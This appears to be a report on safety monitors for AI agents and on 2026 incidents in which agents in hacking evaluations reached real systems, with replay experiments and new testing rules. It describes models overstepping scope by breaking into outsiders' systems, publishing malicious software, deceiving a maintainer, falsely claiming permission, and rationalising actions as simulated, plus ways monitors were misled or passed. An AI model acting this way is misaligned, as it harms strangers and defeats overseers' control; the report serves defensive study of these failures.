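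| Response | Risk that triggers it | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Tasks lost per unsafe run prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| Stop | Over 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% | 1.3 |
| Stop | Over 30% | 5.2% | 20.3% | 1.1 |
| Stop | Over 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.9 |
| Stop | Over 70% | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.9 |
| Warn | Over 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.4 |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. Warnings reduced task completion much less, because an agent that changes its plan can still finish the task. But the agent can ignore a warning, and one run in seven was still unsafe. Developers would need a monitor that can block any action that could seriously harm a stranger.

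AgentSpec's reported results look far better than ProbGuard's, with no dangerous actions and only a small loss of safe tasks, but the two systems were tested under different conditions. Both studies used household tasks from SafeAgentBench, though AgentSpec's loss was measured on a separate set of safe tasks. The ProbGuard paper compares the two systems on cost and convenience, but doesn't report how many unsafe runs AgentSpec would have prevented on ProbGuard's test tasks.

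The researchers also used ProbGuard to predict collisions and traffic violations by a simulated self-driving car. It raised an alarm before every violation in seven scenarios. When set to raise an alarm at any risk over 30 per cent, it gave up to 39 seconds' warning, but it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. Raising the threshold to 70 per cent eliminated the false alarms in their tests, but the warning then came at most 16 seconds ahead, and only a third of a second before one collision and a hundredth of a second before one red-light violation.

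### How far to trust the predicted risk

ProbGuard's predictions depend on small samples. Its developers recorded 30 runs per household task or driving scenario, but they calculated that a formal guarantee would need at least 185 for driving and 530 for household tasks, and about 100,000 in some cases. If three of 30 recorded forms end in a wrong submission, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2 to 27 per cent. A monitor with a 10 per cent threshold could then easily trigger when it should not, or fail to trigger when it should.

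More recordings won't help if the states leave out something important. Suppose users have checked half of the filled forms, and the agent wrongly submits 2 per cent of those and 98 per cent of the rest. If no state records whether a user has checked the form, the chain gives every filled form a risk of 50 per cent. The monitor would be far too strict with checked forms and too lenient with unchecked ones. Updating the agent's language model can also change how the agent moves between states, so developers would need to record new runs after each update.

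### Why these monitors are not shields

Engineers compute a shield from a model of everything the environment might do. This is feasible for a water tank or a small grid, but nobody has such a model of the internet, where any website can change at any time and strangers can reply. AgentMonitor, AgentSpec and ProbGuard work without a complete model, but they don't provide the shield's guarantee.

AgentMonitor depends on a language model's judgement about an action, which can be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. AgentSpec enforces its rules reliably, but only if its checks recognise the danger. A shield also ensures that the system always has a safe action left, whereas an AgentSpec rule may allow a step after which none remains.

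ProbGuard is the closest of the three to a shield, and its developers present it as an extension of shielding. The main difference is that a shield lets a system continue as long as it can stay safe, while ProbGuard estimates how likely the agent is to stay safe if it behaves as it did in the recordings. A shield for the form-filling agent would block only the wrong submission and allow drafting and filling in, because the agent could still decide not to submit. ProbGuard with a 10 per cent threshold stops the agent while it is drafting, because agents like it have often gone on to make the mistake. But the shield needs a reliable way to recognise a wrong submission, and developers may not have one for an unfamiliar website.

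Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm. An agent that has only read web pages can stop without harming anyone, but if it has cancelled a customer's old booking and not yet made the new one, stopping it leaves the customer with no booking. Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent make the new booking before cancelling the old one, or by writing a rule that hands the unfinished job to a person.

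## The 2026 tests in which AI agents acted on real systems

Developers sometimes need to know whether an agent can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks. The usual test is a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the agent attacks a simulated network to find hidden data, the flag. Released models come with filters called *cyber classifiers* that block hacking, and testers switch these off to measure the model's full ability. People outside the test then depend for protection on the sandbox, on whoever is monitoring the run, and on the *scope statement*, the part of the instructions that defines the allowed targets and actions.

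In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that these protections had failed. OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, also disclosed failures within two weeks.

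### Open internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an experiment that compared two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It isolated the agents from its own systems, and none of them tried to break out, but people on the internet had no comparable protection.

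In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. Agents also tried to persuade other people to run harmful code.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
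| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21 per cent of its runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 10 to 36 per cent if the runs were independent, but they were not fully so, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The 44 clean runs are consistent with a rate of up to 6.6 per cent, but they were spread over five models and so show little about any one model.

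The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within about an hour. Detection took about three days because the alarm came from general network monitoring, and AISI had no monitor checking what the agents did during the test. Records of the problem existed, but nobody was reviewing them in time, as with Uber's driver-facing camera before the Tempe crash.

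In the meantime, outsiders who did not know about the test acted as its safety monitors and prevented the worst outcomes. The project's maintainer recognised the malicious code and refused to approve it. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance.

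### An impossible task and no clear limits

Some of AISI's prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within its scope, which left only forbidden ways to get the flag. The mistake can't fully explain why agents went out of scope, because they also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

The prompts also didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models that developers had trained to behave well. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A weaker agent's clean record is poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave, just as a car's past record is poor evidence of how it will drive after a major software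 update.

### What Anthropic found in its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April. Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

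According to their prompts, the agents were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, the test environment, built by the security company Irregular, was connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where the agents could look for the flag.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The July review, which relied on an AI agent to search the records, had missed a set of runs with internet access. The table shows all four incidents.

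| Model | Fault in the test, besides the open connection | What the agent did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target shared its name with a real company | Attacked the company and took user data | The agent lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The prompt set no limits on where to look | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | The session timed out |
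| Internal research model | The target machine shut down partway through the run | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for giving up did not work | Broke into an outsider's system and read one person's data | The agent used up its budget for the run |

In the January incident, the agent had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software, and tried seven more times later in the run. A working exit command might have prevented the break-in.

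Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million records, or 1.9 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

This is reassuring, but four incidents make a small test of a search method. A scan that caught only 47 per cent of such incidents would have a 5 per cent chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan.

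In the July figures, such incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500. That rate may understate how often they occur when agents have internet access, because many of the runs may have had no working connection. At AISI, where every agent could reach the internet, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five.

### From an operational failure to misaligned behaviour

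In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. It reasoned that the agents had attacked real systems because the prompts had led them to treat everything they found as part of the exercise.

By September Anthropic had changed its view. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) identifies two faults in the models themselves. One is *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm.

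The July explanation relied on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that it writes out before acting. Mythos 5 had written again and again that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the model wrote. For the September assessment, researchers replayed parts of the run with altered evidence:

- **Evidence out of context.** Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original run on its own. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly done so for only 1 per cent of actions.
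- **Stronger signs of reality.** Researchers added such signs just before the model committed itself to publishing the malicious software. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent, as before.
- **A plain statement.** When one added line stated outright that the system was on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route. In 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

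The second result is the best evidence against the July explanation. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, evidence against that belief should have made the attack less common. The 79 per cent figure is weaker evidence, because the copies had not read the prompt that falsely said there was no internet access, and researchers had asked them directly whether each result looked real. Part of the gap could therefore come from that prompt.

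Opus 4.7 behaved differently. When researchers questioned it, it said the company was real 89 per cent of the time, but it also claimed it had permission to access the system 75 per cent of the time. It took further action against the company's website in 69 per cent of unaltered replays. Adding proof that the company was real barely changed this rate. A notice forbidding access cut it to 23 per cent, and a direct order from the operator cut it to zero. A clear statement of which systems it was allowed to access might well have stopped this model.

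The internal research model was the encouraging case in July because it stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays, which suggests that the original stop was partly luck. Anthropic had noted in July that three incidents were too few to show that newer models behaved better.

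The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also found no sign that the models pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did. But a false claim about internet access is a poor explanation for AISI's incident, since AISI had given the agents that access.

### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

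Anthropic ran several monitors over the records of the first three incidents. One, *auto mode*, is a blocking monitor from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Another, the offline monitor, is a language model that reads records of internal use, and a second program filters its alarms.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers of released models | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
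| Auto mode, share of actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | Missed, with about 1% of actions flagged | Caught, with about 50% of actions in the attack flagged | Caught |
| New live monitor for sandbox escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The cyber classifiers have a perfect score but would be useless in these tests, because they detect hacking, which is what the tests are for. They flagged the instructions alone, before the agent had done anything. When researchers left the instructions out, the classifiers still flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each run, many of them before the agent reached the internet. A monitor for such a test has to distinguish an attack on the simulated target from an attack on a stranger's system.

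Auto mode comes closer to this, but a denial doesn't end the run. The agent receives the reason and can try something else. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped its attack on the real company after a denial. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions, and auto mode blocked those too. After three denials in a row, auto mode prompts the user to decide what to do, which helps only if someone is there to respond.

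The research model would mostly have got past auto mode. If the monitor had denied each action independently with a probability of 7 per cent, ten harmful actions would have had a 48 per cent chance of all passing. Anthropic suggests that this run looked very much like a normal exercise, which auto mode was instructed to allow.

More worryingly, the offline monitor read Mythos 5's reasoning, which described everything as simulated, and treated the attack as permitted. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of actions, up from about 1 per cent. AgentMonitor also reads the agent's reasoning, so similar text could mislead it.

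But removing the reasoning would not solve the problem. The monitor caught the research model only because that model eventually wrote down the harm it had done, and it flagged nothing when given only the actions. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either version raised an alarm. That would have caught all three incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each version flagged 1 per cent of harmless actions, the two together could flag up to 2 per cent.

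Even if the offline monitor had flagged the Mythos 5 run, a daily review of its alarms would have come too late. The registry that hosted Mythos 5's malicious software removed it in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new software in isolated environments, but the agent got into one company's database.

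The new live monitor can block an action, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic says it reliably catches these behaviours. But the company built it after the incidents to detect this kind of failure, so the three runs are an easy test of it. Its false alarms matter too, because each one ends a legitimate run.

### Repeating the exercise in simulation

Anthropic's researchers then built a simulated version of the faulty exercise, in which a model could get the flag only by going outside the stated scope. A language model simulated the outside world, as in earlier tests with simulated tools. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the tested model broke into an outsider's system, planted malicious software, faked an identity or deceived a person. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things 82 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and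 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, the two newest models.

They also gave the models ordinary programming tasks that could not be completed without testing or breaking the limits of a simulated sandbox.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
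| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models did much better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise but no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7, so Mythos 5 looks like an outlier and there is no steady improvement in that exercise. Results in the sandbox test clearly improved. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave the sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in Anthropic's own figures.

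The rates in the hacking exercise are probably higher than in an ordinary test, because the language model that plays the outside world is also used to provoke bad behaviour. The bigger problem is that whenever a model did severe harm, it had written that something about the situation was fake. In 76 per cent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it described the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it described the infrastructure as real but the people and organisations it met as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after describing the environment as a simulation.

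All of them were right, because it was a simulation. The result could mean that the models do harm only when they correctly recognise that nobody can get hurt. It could also mean that they conclude this too readily, or that they write it to justify what they are about to do.

Suppose a model does severe harm in 60 per cent of the runs in which it concludes that it is in a simulation, and never otherwise. If it recognises a simulated test half of the time, the test will show harm in 30 per cent of runs, close to the figures for the two newest models. On the real internet, its behaviour depends on how often it makes the opposite mistake:

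| How often the model takes the real internet for a simulation | Runs with severe harm on the real internet |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 75% | 45% |

The same test result fits all three rows. The last is plausible, since the internal research model wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated in 75 per cent of replays of the moment when it considered the question. Better simulations would help, because fewer models would recognise them. But only evidence from real systems can show how often a model mistakes the real internet for a simulation, and deliberately collecting that evidence could put strangers at risk.

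The models may have learned this habit in training, which often takes place in simulated environments. Anthropic found that in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model had excused reckless or dishonest actions as harmless because they were simulated. Anthropic could not identify a single cause for the behaviour in the incident.

### Why the tests before release gave no warning

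Anthropic checks every model for misaligned behaviour before releasing it, but those checks did not reveal how far Mythos 5 would go. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. Anthropic has since added such an exercise.

The checks had also failed to clearly distinguish two versions of Mythos 5. One had trained on some tasks that were impossible by design and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The other had trained without them and did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it much more usable, a decision it now calls a mistake.

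In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a version with more of these impossible tasks and scored it for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. It averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. A difference too small to notice in the original tests may therefore have mattered in the one kind of situation those tests left out.

### New rules for testers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that the company paused its hacking tests and resumed them under new rules. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow the same rules. Each one answers a fault in the earlier tests:

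| Rule | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| **Isolation.** By default, the sandbox has no internet access and connects only to the model. Testers verify this before every evaluation. | Anthropic and Irregular did not know that the connection was open. |
| **Solvable tasks.** Testers confirm that the task has a solution. | Some of AISI's prompts made the task look impossible without going out of scope. |
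| **Scope statement.** The prompt names the permitted targets, actions and networks. It gives orders, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making claims about the environment. | Anthropic's prompts said that there was no internet access, which was false, and set no limits. |
| **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. | AISI took three days to notice, and Anthropic took months. |

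Before an evaluation, partners should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape from it, under close supervision and without internet access. If an evaluation needs the internet, partners must separately discuss with Anthropic whether the testers can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its scope.

An order in the prompt is safer than a factual claim because it still applies when the tester has made a mistake. An agent told not to use the internet is still forbidden to use it if it finds a connection, whereas an agent told only that there is no internet has to work out what the connection means.

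Anthropic's experiments show why no single rule is enough. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when researchers reminded it of the scope immediately before it acted, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. The Mythos 5 run lasted more than 1,800 actions, so a scope statement at the start could have lost much of its effect well before the end. Testers could repeat the statement regularly, but a closed network connection blocks access whether or not the model follows instructions.

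Checking beforehand that a task can be solved also misses tasks that become impossible later. The research model's target shut down partway through the run, and the early version of Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable. Testers should also check the target during the run and give the agent a working way to stop. When researchers told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

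The live monitor reads the model's reasoning, which could mislead it, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's offline monitor. A simple rule that raises an alarm whenever the agent contacts an address outside its scope wouldn't have this problem, because it ignores what the agent writes.

AISI has drawn similar lessons and is adding live monitoring, finer control over which parts of the internet an agent can reach, and checks that each task has an intended solution. Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. The Record reports that the incidents raised questions about liability and disclosure as well as containment, but neither set of measures settles what testers owe the outsiders they affect.

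### Cutting off the live internet

The new rules dealt with hacking tests, but on 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases from other evaluations and from employees' use of Claude. The model had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a fee or an access code, and bypassed limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It says the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier incidents.

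Anthropic has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). AISI no longer allows open internet access by default in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

This greatly reduces test risk but makes system risk harder to estimate, because a simulated website reproduces only part of what a real one does. An agent in a simulation is also more likely to conclude that it is in one, which made the replication hard to interpret. Cutting off the internet for evaluations does not address the cases that arose when employees were using Claude for their work.

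Developers could not easily justify live access by pointing to a record of harmless runs. Suppose a company plans 100,000 runs on the live internet and accepts at most 0.1 expected harmful runs. The rate of harmful runs then has to be at most one in a million. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about three million harmless runs to show this, all on the live internet and with the same model. A newer model would probably replace that one before the company finished the runs.

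Partial access is a better option for many tests. AISI's agents needed the internet partly to download tools, and a short list of permitted download sites could have met that need with far less risk to strangers. Other tests could use websites whose owners have agreed to take part, with a blocking monitor between the agent and everything else. These tests would still not show how an agent treats a site that nobody has prepared for it.

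### METR's October review

METR has agreed to investigate the four Anthropic incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to the records and to employees, who may share confidential information. Separately, AISI wants METR to review AISI's own incident.

METR's review of 20 October is smaller and covers a different document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In that report, Anthropic rated the risk of misaligned models causing a catastrophe as "low", up from "very low" in February, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right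 to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the models' limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models become more capable, and Anthropic will depend more on the monitoring that the reviewers doubted.
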